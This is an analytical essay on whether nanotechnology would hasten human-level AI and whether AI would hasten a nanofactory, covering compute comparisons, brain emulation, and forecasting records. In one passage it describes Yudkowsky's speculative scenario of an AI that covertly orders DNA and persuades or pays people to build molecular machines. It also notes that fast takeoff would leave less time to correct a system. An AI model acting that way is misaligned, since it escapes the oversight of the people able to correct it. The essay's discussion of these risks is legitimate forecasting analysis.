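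For comparison, NVIDIA publishes specifications for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its Rubin chips, the AI accelerators it began shipping in 2026. The site's peak speed is 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second with 4-bit numbers, the least precise format NVIDIA lists for training, and 1.6 × 10²⁰ with 16-bit numbers.

Dividing by 100 million watts gives the efficiencies in the table. The last column shows how long a one-megawatt machine would need for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimated in 2025 that training xAI's language model Grok 4 took roughly that many operations.

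| Machine | Operations per second per watt | Nanocomputer's advantage | Training run on one megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's nanocomputer | 10¹⁶ instructions | – | 14 hours |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 1.4 × 10¹³ | about 700 times | 1.1 years |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 7 × 10¹² | about 1,400 times | 2.3 years |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 1.6 × 10¹² | about 6,000 times | 10 years |

Running on one megawatt, the nanocomputer would perform 10²² operations a second, so 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take 50,000 seconds, or just under 14 hours. If Drexler's cooling figure is right as well, the computing core would occupy about ten cubic centimetres, or two teaspoons. A nanofactory producing a kilogram every 10,000 seconds could make that volume of diamond in about six minutes.

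The advantage in the table is only a rough guide, because instructions and floating-point operations are different units. An instruction is one step of a program, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. A floating-point operation is arithmetic on numbers that may have a fractional part, and it takes much less circuitry at 4 bits than at 32. If one of Drexler's instructions is equivalent to a 32-bit operation on an ordinary part of the Rubin chip, his machine would be ahead by a factor of nearly 200,000. But few people train AI that way, so the smaller factors are more relevant.

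The comparison could also understate the nanocomputer's performance. Its energy budget allows about 100,000 gate switchings per instruction, but multiplying two low-precision numbers takes far fewer. A nanocomputer designed for AI might therefore do many times better than 10¹⁶.

Other omissions make the 14-hour figure too optimistic. It assumes that every part of the machine is busy all the time, which never happens in practice, usually because memory can't supply data fast enough. A Rubin chip can perform 3.5 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations a second but can read only 1.92 × 10¹³ bytes a second from its memory, so it has to do about 1,800 operations with each byte to stay fully busy. A one-megawatt nanocomputer with the same balance would have to move more than 5 × 10¹⁸ bytes a second through two teaspoons of machinery, and Drexler's list doesn't include a memory speed.

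Chip designers already have this problem. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* relays an unofficial report that Nvidia raised each chip's power rating from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. The article notes that some of the extra power could go to speeding up memory and the links between chips, which increasingly limit AI systems.

Faster arithmetic would not supply new training data either. Developers could use spare computing to generate practice problems whose answers a program can check, as they already do in mathematics and coding, but this works less well for tasks where nobody can check the answer quickly. They would also have to write software for an unfamiliar machine.

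However, the example leaves out faster experiments, which may be the largest benefit. A team that could finish a full-scale training run overnight could test a new idea every day instead of every few months. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) argued that better hardware in general improves software too, because more computing power lets researchers test algorithms faster.

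### Could computing power replace understanding?

Part of the argument that nanocomputers would hasten AI is that they would let people build it with less understanding. Yudkowsky (2006), in a chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks, described researchers who gradually accumulate working algorithms and end up with an AI they do not deeply understand. He thought that any increase in the world's computing power would lower the minimum of theory needed to reach that point. He joked about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months.

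The claim is plausible because search can replace understanding. An engineer who doesn't understand flight can still design a wing by testing a million random shapes and keeping the best, if tests are cheap enough. Eth mentions that AI developers might "brute-force" a system they don't understand well, or use genetic algorithms, which produce many variants of a program, keep the ones that score best and vary those again. Evolution produced human intelligence by a similar process without any understanding, though it took a very long time and used the whole planet.

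Computing power can substitute for understanding only if someone has a procedure for turning one into the other. Without such a procedure, the extra computing power goes to other uses, and AI still depends on a new idea. Writers on the subject call this a hardware overhang, meaning a stock of computing power far beyond what the best AI software uses. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) describes a scenario in which computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence prove extremely hard to find. By the time someone finds them, there is already enough cheap hardware to run human-level AI on a huge scale.

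An overhang is therefore a sign that extra computing power did not bring AI much sooner, but it would affect what happened after AI arrived. The first human-level system could run as a great many copies at once, or think much faster than a person. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Nick Bostrom, 1997) estimates that simulating a brain neuron by neuron would need about 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that rate, the one-megawatt nanocomputer could run 100,000 simulations using ten watts each, compared with about twenty watts for a human brain.

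Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, expected atomically precise manufacturing to speed up an AI's progress from below human level to superintelligence. They counted this among the technology's main harms because people would have less time to correct the system. They added that this progress depends heavily on software, so better hardware might be a relatively small factor, and that a nanofactory's computers would affect AI only if someone used them for it. A government that controlled the first nanofactory might forbid that use, although the commercial and military reasons to allow it would be very strong.

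### What the record since 2012 suggests

In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a neural network trained on two graphics chips made for video games. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Thirteen years later, training Grok 4 took about a billion times as many. Training computation for the largest systems grew about fivefold a year over that period, and all of that growth came from better conventional chips, more of them, and longer runs.

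Algorithms improved too. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012, a further gain of almost threefold a year. If both rates are right, computing power accounted for about three fifths of the progress on a logarithmic scale, and algorithms for the rest. Ho's team also concluded that computing power had contributed more.

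A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT suggests that the algorithms' share of progress depended more on computing power than it had seemed. They retrained small models with and without the main inventions of the period, and surveyed published results for others. At small scale, all of these improvements together cut the computation needed by less than a factor of 100, whereas the earlier estimate implied a factor of about 22,000. Most of the difference came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation, so a researcher limited to small machines would have seen much less reason to switch.

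This is good evidence for a modest version of Yudkowsky's claim. Developers built systems that write software and prove theorems without first working out a theory of intelligence, largely by training bigger networks on more data. In his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky used alchemy as a comparison for the early hope that layered networks trained by backpropagation would be intelligent. Yet developers still train these systems with backpropagation, which adjusts each connection in a network according to its share of the error. The method needed far more computing power than the early researchers had, some better designs, and an enormous amount of text.

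The record does not show that computing power was enough by itself. An older network with a billion times the computation would have performed much worse than a transformer, and no amount of computation would have helped without training text. The record also does not show that the same trade will continue up to human-level AI.

For the same power, a nanocomputer would do between about 700 and 6,000 times as much computing as the Rubin chips. Training computation grows about fivefold a year, so this advantage equals four to five and a half years of growth. Because algorithms are improving too, it equals only about three years of overall progress. The gain could be larger if a nanofactory also made power equipment cheap, since developers would no longer be limited to the same number of watts. Limits on memory and data could make it smaller. The estimate is crude, but a few years is much less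 than one might expect from a machine that could do a year's computing in an afternoon.

### Scanning the brain

The other route from nanotechnology to AI is through neuroscience. Eth, then an applied physicist at Yale, compared three ways to reach human-level AI and asked what technologies each needs.

- **AI built from scratch**, which he called "de novo", comes from programmers who devise the algorithms themselves. It needs computing hardware and AI research, and he thought that enough of both would suffice.
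- **Brain-inspired AI**, or "neuromorphic" AI, borrows certain principles from the brain. It needs hardware and neuroscience, especially a conceptual grasp of how the brain processes information.
- **Whole brain emulation** copies a particular person's brain. It needs less conceptual understanding but much more detail, more hardware to simulate that detail, and in Eth's view a new instrument to gather it.

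The instrument is the nanoscale neural probe, a sensor small enough to record events inside a single cell. Many probes would work in parallel in a living brain. Eth argues for them starting from the limits of other methods. An electron microscope can map the brain's wiring in great detail, but only in slices of dead tissue, so it cannot record activity. MRI scanners can image a living brain but cannot show single synapses, the junctions between neurons. A patch clamp, a fine glass tube sealed against a cell, records a few signals from one neuron or a small group.

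This matters mainly because, in Eth's view, neurons are more than simple switches and the wiring diagram doesn't hold all the information. Neurons compute within their cell bodies and branches as well as by firing. They communicate through about ten common neurotransmitters, some 200 less common chemicals, and local electric fields. Synapses also take part in the processing, as do glial cells, which neuroscientists had long ignored. Much of the brain's work therefore happens at the scale of nanometres. Because cells often behave differently in a dish, Eth concluded that researchers would have to study this activity at that scale in a living brain.

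Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had argued in 2008 that emulation was possible without nanotechnology. They proposed running many automated electron microscopes in parallel to map the brain's structure, and using laboratory experiments on neurons to work out their behaviour. Researchers would then refine a model until it matched the experiments. Eth was "very doubtful" that this would capture enough detail. They disagree about how much subcellular chemistry a working emulation has to reproduce, and nobody will know until someone gets an emulation to work or understands why it fails.

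Eth expected the probes to change the order in which the three kinds of AI arrive. They would help emulation most, because emulation is hardly possible without them. They would help brain-inspired AI somewhat less, because its designers can use their own algorithms where they don't know how the brain works. They would do little for AI built from scratch. Eth welcomed this because he thought emulation was the safest of the three and brain-inspired AI the most dangerous.

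Suppose, for illustration, that without probes brain-inspired AI would arrive in 2050 and emulation in 2055, and that with probes brain-inspired AI would arrive in 2045 and emulation in 2040. If AI built from scratch would not arrive until 2070, the probes would make emulation the first to arrive and bring human-level AI forward ten years, from 2050 to 2040. If AI built from scratch would arrive in 2035, the probes would not change the date of the first human-level AI.

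Events since 2017 favour the second case. Eth wrote that very little AI research was aimed explicitly at general intelligence. Several of the world's richest companies now openly pursue that goal. Their language models belong on the from-scratch path, although neuroscience loosely influenced their historical development. Recent progress in these models has not relied on recordings from inside living neurons.

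Yudkowsky had another reason to doubt that emulation would come first, even with molecular nanotechnology. A nanofactory that could make the probes could also make the computers, and simulating a brain in full biological detail takes far more computation than the brain's useful work requires. Before anyone could run the scan, researchers would have had years of detailed pictures of neural circuits and more than enough hardware to try simpler designs, and he expected one of those designs to succeed first. By his reasoning, the probes could still affect when AI arrives, because the pictures might help researchers build the simpler design.

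This route also depends less on a nanofactory than it seems to. Someone might make a nanoscale probe with chip-manufacturing methods or engineered proteins decades before anybody has a nanofactory. A nanofactory would make probes cheap and plentiful, but neuroscientists would not have to wait for one.

### How strong is the link now?

In the 1990s it was reasonable to think AI hardware might require nanotechnology. Even then, Bostrom expected ordinary chip progress to reach his figure of 10¹⁷ operations a second between about 2015 and 2024, and Omohundro made a similar forecast a decade later. They were right about the hardware, since three Rubin chips now exceed 10¹⁷ operations a second with 4-bit numbers, and 25 do so with 16-bit numbers. These operations are cruder than those Bostrom had in mind, but a large site has tens of thousands of chips.

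The link has grown stronger in one respect, because developers now have methods that reliably turn more computation into better performance. They would put a nanocomputer to work as soon as they could program it. If one had existed in 2006, AI researchers would have had little idea how to use most of its power, leaving much of it as an overhang.

The time that nanotechnology could save in reaching human-level AI has shrunk. A nanofactory could bring AI forward by at most the time between the nanofactory's arrival and the date AI would have arrived without it. If Brockman is right that AGI is a couple of years away, a nanofactory would have to appear almost immediately to make any difference, and nobody has yet built even a small part of one.

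The link would matter again if AI progress stalled well short of human level, and which route helped more would depend on the cause of the stall. If the cause was a shortage of electricity or an end to improvements in silicon chips, nanocomputers would solve the problem, and a nanofactory might bring human-level AI many years sooner. If developers ran out of useful data, or found that their methods could not learn some essential skill, a thousand times more computation might help very little. Recordings from living brains would then be more useful, because they could show researchers how the brain, the one known example of general intelligence, does what the machines cannot.

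## Would advanced AI bring a nanofactory sooner?

Advanced AI would probably bring a nanofactory sooner, if one is possible at all. AI could save more time in developing a nanofactory than nanotechnology could save in developing AI, because most of the work on a nanofactory has yet to be done. Estimates of how long that work would take once advanced AI exists range from a week to several decades. The disagreement is mostly about how much of the work AI could do by reasoning and calculation, and how much would have to wait for experiments.

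### From automated engineering to superintelligence

Drexler made an early version of the claim in *Engines of Creation*. He distinguished technical AI, which deals with the physical world, from social AI, which deals with human minds. He expected technical AI to automate engineering by proposing designs, calculating how they would behave and improving them, all far faster than a human engineer could.

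The Foresight Institute has an economic reason to want the same kind of system. It expects a nanofactory's products to cost only tens of cents per kilogram to make, so designing them might be the largest expense. It thinks the most useful AI would do engineering and technical work without reproducing the full range of human thought. If so, AI could speed up nanotechnology for years before anyone builds human-level AI.

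In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) wrote that the first superintelligence would probably soon develop any technology we can now foresee, including mature molecular manufacturing. He argued that such an intellect would, by definition, do research better than any person, and possibly better than all of humanity together.

The definition guarantees better research but doesn't specify how long any particular project would take. Bostrom thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. That step could mostly involve rewriting software, whereas building a nanofactory requires laboratory equipment that nobody has made yet.

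Bostrom also pointed out that AI systems are cheap to copy. The founder of a molecular nanotechnology company wrote in an online debate that no laboratory was doing the necessary research, and that none could easily start without years of preparation. In a field that small, ten thousand competent AI researchers would make a large difference, even if none was better than a good human chemist.

Drexler now thinks AI has removed an obstacle that held the field back for forty years. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he recalls his 1981 proposal to start with protein design as a way toward building machines that position reactive molecules. Protein design proved possible but remarkably difficult until deep learning made it much easier. He still calls the remaining chain of developments long, from engineering whole systems of proteins through several more generations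 of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck again and AI to determine how fast the work advances.

He gives no date. He also says readers can set nanotechnology aside for most purposes, because more ordinary advances in robotics and automated research would have broadly similar effects.

### Choosing a route and designing the parts

To build a nanofactory, researchers would have to choose a route, design molecules, calculate how they would react, make and test them, and then expand production. AI has helped with some of these tasks much more than with others.

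Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, found that most estimates of the time needed to develop an assembler ranged from one to four decades. They thought a workable design could shorten that time significantly, even if nobody could yet build it. Engineers could work backwards from the finished machine to a simpler one that could make it, then to a simpler one still, until they reached one that a present-day laboratory could build.

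A clear design can help experimenters decide which skills to develop, as Freitas and Merkle argue. They reject the objection that a design cannot speed anything up while laboratories lack the skill to build it. But the design has to be sound, because a plan with ten intermediate machines fails if one of them relies on a reaction that doesn't happen.

AI could help by comparing many such plans. So far, it has influenced the choice of route most by making proteins easier to design, which strengthens the case for the soft path.

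The order of a protein's amino acids largely determines the shape it folds into. Living cells use 20 common amino acids, so a chain of 100 has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences. A designer has to find one that folds as intended.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict proteins' shapes from their sequences by training on structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. By 2020 it could predict many shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them. Newer programs called diffusion models design proteins by starting from a random arrangement and refining it step by step into a plausible protein with the features the designer wants.

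In 2025, researchers in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington reported using such methods to design enzymes that break ester bonds. These enzymes must hold several chemical groups in exactly the right places around the molecule they act on. X-ray structures of active designs matched the computer models to within a tenth of a nanometre. Drexler's machinery would need about the same accuracy, but a nanofactory would have to achieve it with moving arms rather than inside one folded molecule.

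Software for molecular design has improved considerably since the mid-2010s. *Artificial Intelligence for Nanoscale Design*, by Duettmann and Lewis, reports that chemists and programmers at Foresight Institute workshops in 2016 and 2017 wanted software that could search millions of molecular designs and predict the structure of a chain from its building blocks. Their existing programs could narrow two million candidate molecules to about a thousand, of which ten or twenty might bind well to a chosen protein, but could not identify those ten or twenty.

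AI has since provided much of what they wanted for proteins. They also wanted a reliable database of molecular machines and a program that could predict how a molecule changes when someone manipulates it, for example with a microscope tip. These are harder to provide for stiff diamond machinery, because no working machines exist to measure.

### Calculating a reaction

Drexler writes that existing molecular dynamics programs can easily model the machinery he has in mind. These programs usually treat atoms roughly as balls joined by springs and calculate how they move. The company founder partly agrees. He thinks such programs are good enough for parts so stiff and slow that their motion neither makes nor breaks bonds, and he expects AI to make engineers far more productive at designing those parts.

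But mechanosynthesis works by making and breaking bonds, which a ball-and-spring model cannot represent. To predict a reaction, a chemist has to calculate how the electrons rearrange. An exact quantum calculation quickly becomes impossible as the number of electrons grows, so chemists use approximations, and the more accurate ones require more computation.

The table uses the founder's figures for how the amount of computing each type of calculation needs grows with *n*, the size of the system. The last column shows how much larger a system a chemist could model with a computer a thousand times as powerful.

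| Type of calculation | Growth in cost | Cost when the system doubles in size | Gain in size from 1,000 times the computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and springs | n² | 4 times | 32 times |
| Cheaper quantum methods | n³ | 8 times | 10 times |
| Costlier quantum approximations | n⁴ | 16 times | 5.6 times |
| Highly accurate quantum methods | n⁷ | 128 times | 2.7 times |

Better hardware alone is therefore a poor solution. If a chemist can now model 20 atoms with a highly accurate method, a computer a thousand times as powerful would raise the limit to about 54.

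The founder reports that the available programs are nowhere near precise enough to find motions that would reliably build diamond-like structures. Some of his supporting claims overstate the programs' limits. He wrote that a program with n⁷ scaling could simulate nothing larger than helium, but chemists routinely apply such methods to molecules of a dozen or more atoms. He also wrote that density functional theory, the most widely used of the faster quantum methods, ignores the subtle ways in which electrons affect one another. The theory does approximate these effects, although common versions handle the weak attraction between nearby surfaces badly unless chemists add a correction.

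His main complaint is still serious. The methods fast enough for practical use often have errors larger than the energy differences that decide which reaction occurs. Even small errors matter because a reaction's rate is roughly proportional to exp(−*E*/*RT*), where *E* is the energy barrier the molecules must cross and *RT* is about 2.5 kilojoules per mole at room temperature. An error of 10 kilojoules per mole in the barrier, which is common with the faster methods, changes the predicted rate by a factor of about 55. An error of 20 changes it by a factor of about 3,000. If two reactions compete at the same spot, the calculation can easily be wrong about which one is faster.

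The founder says this has already happened, when simulations that used little computing power gave very precise predictions about diamond-building reactions that then failed in the laboratory. He adds that the atoms on silicon and gold surfaces rearrange themselves in ways these simulations don't predict, and that anyone building on such a surface has to know about the rearrangement.

Machine-learned force fields avoid some of this computation. A neural network trains on the results of many quantum calculations until it can predict the forces on atoms directly, which is much faster than running a new quantum calculation. Ben Goertzel proposed something similar at the Foresight workshops, having an AI "simulate the simulator". In 2025, Meta and its research partners released Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million density functional theory calculations on systems of up to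 350 atoms. Producing it took billions of processor-hours, but other researchers can now train models on it without repeating that work.

These models reproduce the errors in their training data. A network that matched density functional theory perfectly would still be wrong wherever the theory is wrong. AlphaFold had better data to train on, hundreds of thousands of measured structures, but hardly any measurements exist for diamond machine parts or the reactions that would make them.

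Developers could check a model of these reactions against highly accurate calculations on small groups of atoms. The founder was therefore a little too pessimistic when he concluded that someone could train such a model but would have no way to assess its accuracy. By his own account, one model trained only on crystals also worked very well for liquids and gases. But success with liquids does not guarantee success with a diamond surface under a moving tip, and only experiments on such surfaces can show whether a model is accurate there.

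### Making and testing

AI has done less of the physical work than the design work, but researchers have started to automate it. In 2020 a German team reported that a program had learned by trial and error to lift single molecules off a silver surface with a scanning probe microscope. *Autonomous AI assistant develops advanced nanostructures* (Schreiber, 2025) describes a more ambitious project at Graz University of Technology in Austria, which has 1.19 million euros for a five-year attempt to let AI place molecules on a surface. The software would plan the order of construction and guide the microscope's tip, allowing for the chance that a molecule lands the wrong way round.

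Oliver Hofmann, who leads the project, told Schreiber that a person needs several minutes to place one molecule, and that complex structures require thousands of them. Each device in Drexler's factory would perform a million operations a second. A person who takes three minutes per molecule is 180 million times slower, and an AI that placed one molecule every second would still be a million times slower. Setting a molecule down on a surface is also easier than bonding it to one spot on a half-finished part.

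Testing would take a long time too, because a machine with many parts needs very reliable reactions. If each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, a part that takes 1,000 steps comes out perfect only 37 percent of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that a reaction fails less than once in a million attempts, engineers would need about three million attempts in a row without a failure. One microscope working at three minutes per attempt would take 17 years. At one attempt per second, it would take 35 days, and a hundred microscopes working at that speed would take a little over eight hours.

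Automation can therefore remove much of the waiting from repetitive tests, but it saves less time when each experiment depends on the result of the last one. If a tip is made of the wrong material, someone has to design another, make it, clean it, cool it and try again, and these steps must happen in order however many microscopes are available.

At the Foresight workshops, Goertzel preferred to connect AI to simulators because using laboratory equipment would be cumbersome and expensive. This was sensible for a small software project, but it does not help with reactions that the simulators model incorrectly.

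Automated laboratories have since become more common, and their results also need checking. In 2023 the builders of A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days by mixing and heating powders. Other chemists re-examined the measurements and concluded that it had probably made no new materials, partly because the automated analysis of its X-ray data was unreliable. Automation saves little time if a laboratory makes samples faster than it can identify them. A-Lab's methods are also a long way from mechanosynthesis, since heating a powder doesn't control where each atom goes.

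### A week, a few years or decades?

Yudkowsky gave the best-known fast estimate in his 2006 chapter. He imagined an AI that thinks a million times as fast as a person and has learned to predict how proteins fold. It designs DNA sequences for useful proteins, orders the materials from companies that deliver by post, and persuades or pays someone to mix them. The proteins assemble themselves into a crude molecular machine that accepts instructions from outside, and that machine builds a better one.

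He thought the process might take about a week, or more than 19,000 years of thinking at the AI's speed. He presented this as speculation and added that he might find a better plan with so much time to think.

AI tools such as AlphaFold have been able to predict many protein structures for several years, but nobody has built a nanofactory. This suggests that protein folding was only one of many obstacles. Knowing the shape of a single protein does not tell a designer how hundreds of different proteins will move, stick together and react in the same beaker. The lack of a nanofactory does not refute Yudkowsky, because his scenario requires a general intelligence that can plan the whole project, and AlphaFold is a specialised tool.

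A simple calculation shows what such a fast estimate requires. Suppose people would need 40 years to build a nanofactory, the top of Freitas and Merkle's range. They would spend some of that time thinking and the rest doing physical work, such as running experiments and building equipment. The table shows how long the project would take if AI did all the thinking instantly, first with the physical work unchanged and then with AI cutting that work to a tenth.

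| Physical work as a share of the 40 years | Time left if thinking is instant | Time left if AI also cuts physical work to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 years | 2 years |
| 20% | 8 years | 10 months |
| 5% | 2 years | 10 weeks |
| 0.05% | 1 week | less than a day |

Faster thinking alone could finish the project in a week only if physical work made up no more than about one two-thousandth of it. An AI that thinks a million times as fast as people would then have little advantage over one that thinks a hundred thousand times as fast, because experiments would take up nearly all the time in both cases. Choosing better experiments and running more of them at once would make a bigger difference.

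Yudkowsky's estimate therefore assumes that a superintelligence could infer almost everything it needs from existing knowledge. One argument for this is that people have not learned everything they could from the data they have. A superintelligence might notice patterns that chemists have missed, or invent better ways to calculate reactions. It could also restrict itself to reactions it can predict with confidence, since it needs only one design that works.

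*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, cites the many inventions that scientists predicted decades or centuries before anyone built them. This history is good evidence that reasoning can show what is possible long before experiments do. It is weaker evidence that construction can follow quickly, because some of those inventions had to wait for materials and skills that nobody could acquire just by thinking.

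The company founder rejected the premise. One of his critics asked him to imagine 10,000 of the smartest engineers and scientists, immortal and with perfect memories, who could think for a billion years but run almost no useful experiments. The critic thought they might have a 40 percent chance of inventing molecular nanotechnology. The founder said they would have no chance, just as a billion years of thought wouldn't help them work out how many fingers he was holding behind his back.

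The comparison is fair when the answer can't be worked out from existing evidence. But engineers can often choose a design that works whatever the answer is. Someone who doesn't know exactly how strong a batch of steel is can use more of it. Nanofactory designers would have some of this freedom, since they could choose reactions that favour the desired product by a wide margin. They would still need many such reactions, and they might learn only by experiment that a surface behaves in a way no one had predicted.

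A real AI project could run experiments too, so the number of rounds it needs matters most. If the work took 100 rounds, each depending on the last, the experiments would take almost four years at two weeks per round, or just over three months at one day per round. The founder expects years of difficult laboratory work whether a person or a machine is in charge. He runs a company in the field and knows the practical problems, so his view deserves considerable weight, but he has no more experience than anyone else of what a superintelligence could do.

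*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of progress in technology in general in a few years. If people working without AI would build a nanofactory within a century, then by that estimate AI might do it in a few years, much as Omohundro predicted in 2007. However, a general rate of progress may not apply to a field that starts with almost no laboratories and very little data.

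A few years seems more plausible than a week, because finishing in a week would require nearly every calculation to be right the first time, in the area of chemistry where calculations are least reliable. It could also take several decades if the work required many slow experiments in sequence or if only an unusual design could succeed.

### Expanding production

A nanofactory project would need microscopes, vacuum chambers, purified chemicals and computers, so it might go faster if AI also expanded ordinary industry. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated how quickly industry could expand without any new technology. He used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Once robots can replace workers, the economy can produce every input it needs, including more robots, and reinvest most of its output in further growth.

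Binder found that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. At first, overall production would take several years to double, and electricity generation about four, because there are so few robots and automated factories today.

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* gives a starting point of about 16,000 humanoid robots made in 2025, with production recently doubling every six months. The supply of precision reducers, the gear units in a robot's joints, currently limits output to about 500,000 a year. At the recent pace, manufacturers would reach that limit in about two and a half years, although Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise it.

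If AI could complete the laboratory work on a nanofactory in a few years, it would have to do most of it with roughly today's industrial base. This may not slow it down much, because a research programme uses a tiny share of the world's steel and electricity. The programme is more likely to run short of specialised instruments and people or robots to operate them.

Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, discusses an industrial explosion in three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, autonomous machines build more of themselves, and in the third, atomically precise manufacturing takes over. The paper also discusses the case for an economy that eventually doubles every week. The order of the phases is plausible because ordinary robots need no new chemistry. But the phases need not happen in this order, since a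 laboratory could develop a nanofactory while most of the world's factories still employed people.

A working nanofactory could copy itself, so expanding production would be comparatively quick. Most of the delay between advanced AI and widespread nanotechnology would therefore come before the first nanofactory was built.

Ordinary automation might also reduce the demand for a nanofactory. If robots could already make houses, cars and solar panels cheaply, fewer people would need a new way to make them. Companies and governments would still have reasons to want a nanofactory, especially for better computers and faster growth, but they might not treat it as urgent.

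### How long the gap might be

If chemistry rules out a nanofactory, no intelligence can build one, and it will never arrive, even after advanced AI does. An AI might instead find the best alternative, perhaps machinery closer to that of living cells. It might also prove the design impossible much sooner than people would, and spare them decades of work on it.

If many years passed after human-level AI without a nanofactory, that would be evidence that the chemistry doesn't work. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a nanofactory is possible and, if it is, a 50 percent chance that AI will help build one within ten years of human-level AI. If the ten years passed without one, they should lower their estimate that a nanofactory is possible from 50 to 33 percent. Someone more confident in AI, who put the second chance at 95 percent, should lower theirs from 50 to about 5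 percent. Both calculations assume that somebody makes a serious attempt. If governments banned the research, or AI developers put their systems to work on other things, ten years without a nanofactory would be much weaker evidence.

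## Which is likely to arrive first?

Human-level AI will very probably arrive before a nanofactory. AI systems already do some skilled work well enough that people pay for it, and developers spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year improving them. In the most advanced published work on building with positioned molecules, the largest pattern contained 18 carbon atoms. Twenty years ago Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of both technologies, expected the opposite order.

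### The forecasting record

Forecasts of human-level AI have a longer history of failure than forecasts of molecular nanotechnology. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Later forecasters paid more attention to the growth of computing power and chose later dates. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Bostrom argued in 1997 for a date in the first third of the twenty-first century.

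In 1995 *Wired* asked five researchers when the first molecular assembler would appear. Their answers ranged from 2000 to 2025, and Drexler's was 2015. In the following decade, Phoenix's Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thought a nanofactory might exist soon after 2010 and almost certainly would by about 2025.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Forecast | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
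| Simon | 1965 | Machines that can do any human work by 1985 | Wrong |
| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Drexler | 1995 | Molecular assembler in 2015 | Wrong |
| Bostrom | 1997 | Superhuman AI by about 2033 | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | Molecular nanotechnology by 2010 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky's institute | 2001 | Its own AI surpasses people between 2005 and 2020 | Wrong |
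| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | 2000s | Nanofactory almost certain by about 2025 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Full molecular nanotechnology in about 2025 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Superhuman AI in 2029 | Open |

All the nanotechnology forecasts in the table have failed, but some longer ones are still open. Freitas and Merkle's range of one to four decades runs until 2044. The Foresight Institute has discussed a forecast by the science broadcaster James Burke that self-copying "nanofabricators" will be in widespread use by 2042. The AI forecasts that are still open look much more plausible than they did ten years ago, whereas the remaining nanotechnology forecasts would come true only if progress suddenly accelerated.

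One reason for the difference is that Vinge, Bostrom and Kurzweil could extrapolate from computing power per dollar, which had grown steadily for decades and kept growing. The nanotechnology forecasters had no comparable trend, because nobody was making crude nanofactories that improved from year to year. They had to guess how long it would take to get from a design to a first machine.

A few people did expect AI first. Tim Tyler, commenting on Yudkowsky's *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), wrote that building minds is much easier than building bodies, partly because a mind needs only a tiny number of component types. Language models fit this description well, since they consist mostly of a few kinds of arithmetic repeated an enormous number of times. A nanofactory would need many different reactions, tools and moving parts, and somebody would have to get each of them to work. Tyler also expected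 each technology to speed up the other.

### A decade, given the money

In interviews for Open Philanthropy's 2015 review, Drexler and Phoenix suggested that, with substantial investment and agreement on how to develop it, atomically precise manufacturing powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade. Jones, Moriarty and Marblestone all expected it to take longer, and that decade has now passed.

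Neither condition held at the start. In 2013 the Foresight Institute took in about $814,000, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, another non-profit in the field, took in $2,194. The US government was spending more than $1.5 billion a year on nanotechnology in the broad sense, but Open Philanthropy knew of no focused programme to develop atomically precise manufacturing. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field.

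One company, CBN Nano Technologies, later received money on that scale. It belongs to the same group as the Canadian Bank Note Company, an Ottawa firm that makes currency and passports. The Government of Canada promised C$40 million towards a C$220 million project in *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019). Canadian Bank Note was to provide the other C$180 million, according to BetaKit. The total was about US$170 million at the time, and the project was to last five years, according to Henderson (2019) in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification*.

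So the first condition was partly met, but only from 2019, and the second was not met. The Canadian company chose the hard path, which starts from scanning probe microscopes. Drexler still prefers to start from proteins, and no programme of similar size was trying to build a nanofactory his way. The 2015 forecast therefore never had a fair test. It would have been hard to refute anyway, since Drexler and Phoenix said only that success within a decade might be possible.

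The Canadian government made a bolder prediction, announcing that the project would be the first to carry out atomically precise manufacturing on a commercial scale. Ottawa Business Journal's *Ottawa nano-tech firm lands $40M from feds to manufacture better bills* more cautiously described an investment in finding out whether such manufacturing can be done at all. Seven years later, the company has published experiments that place or remove a few atoms at a time.

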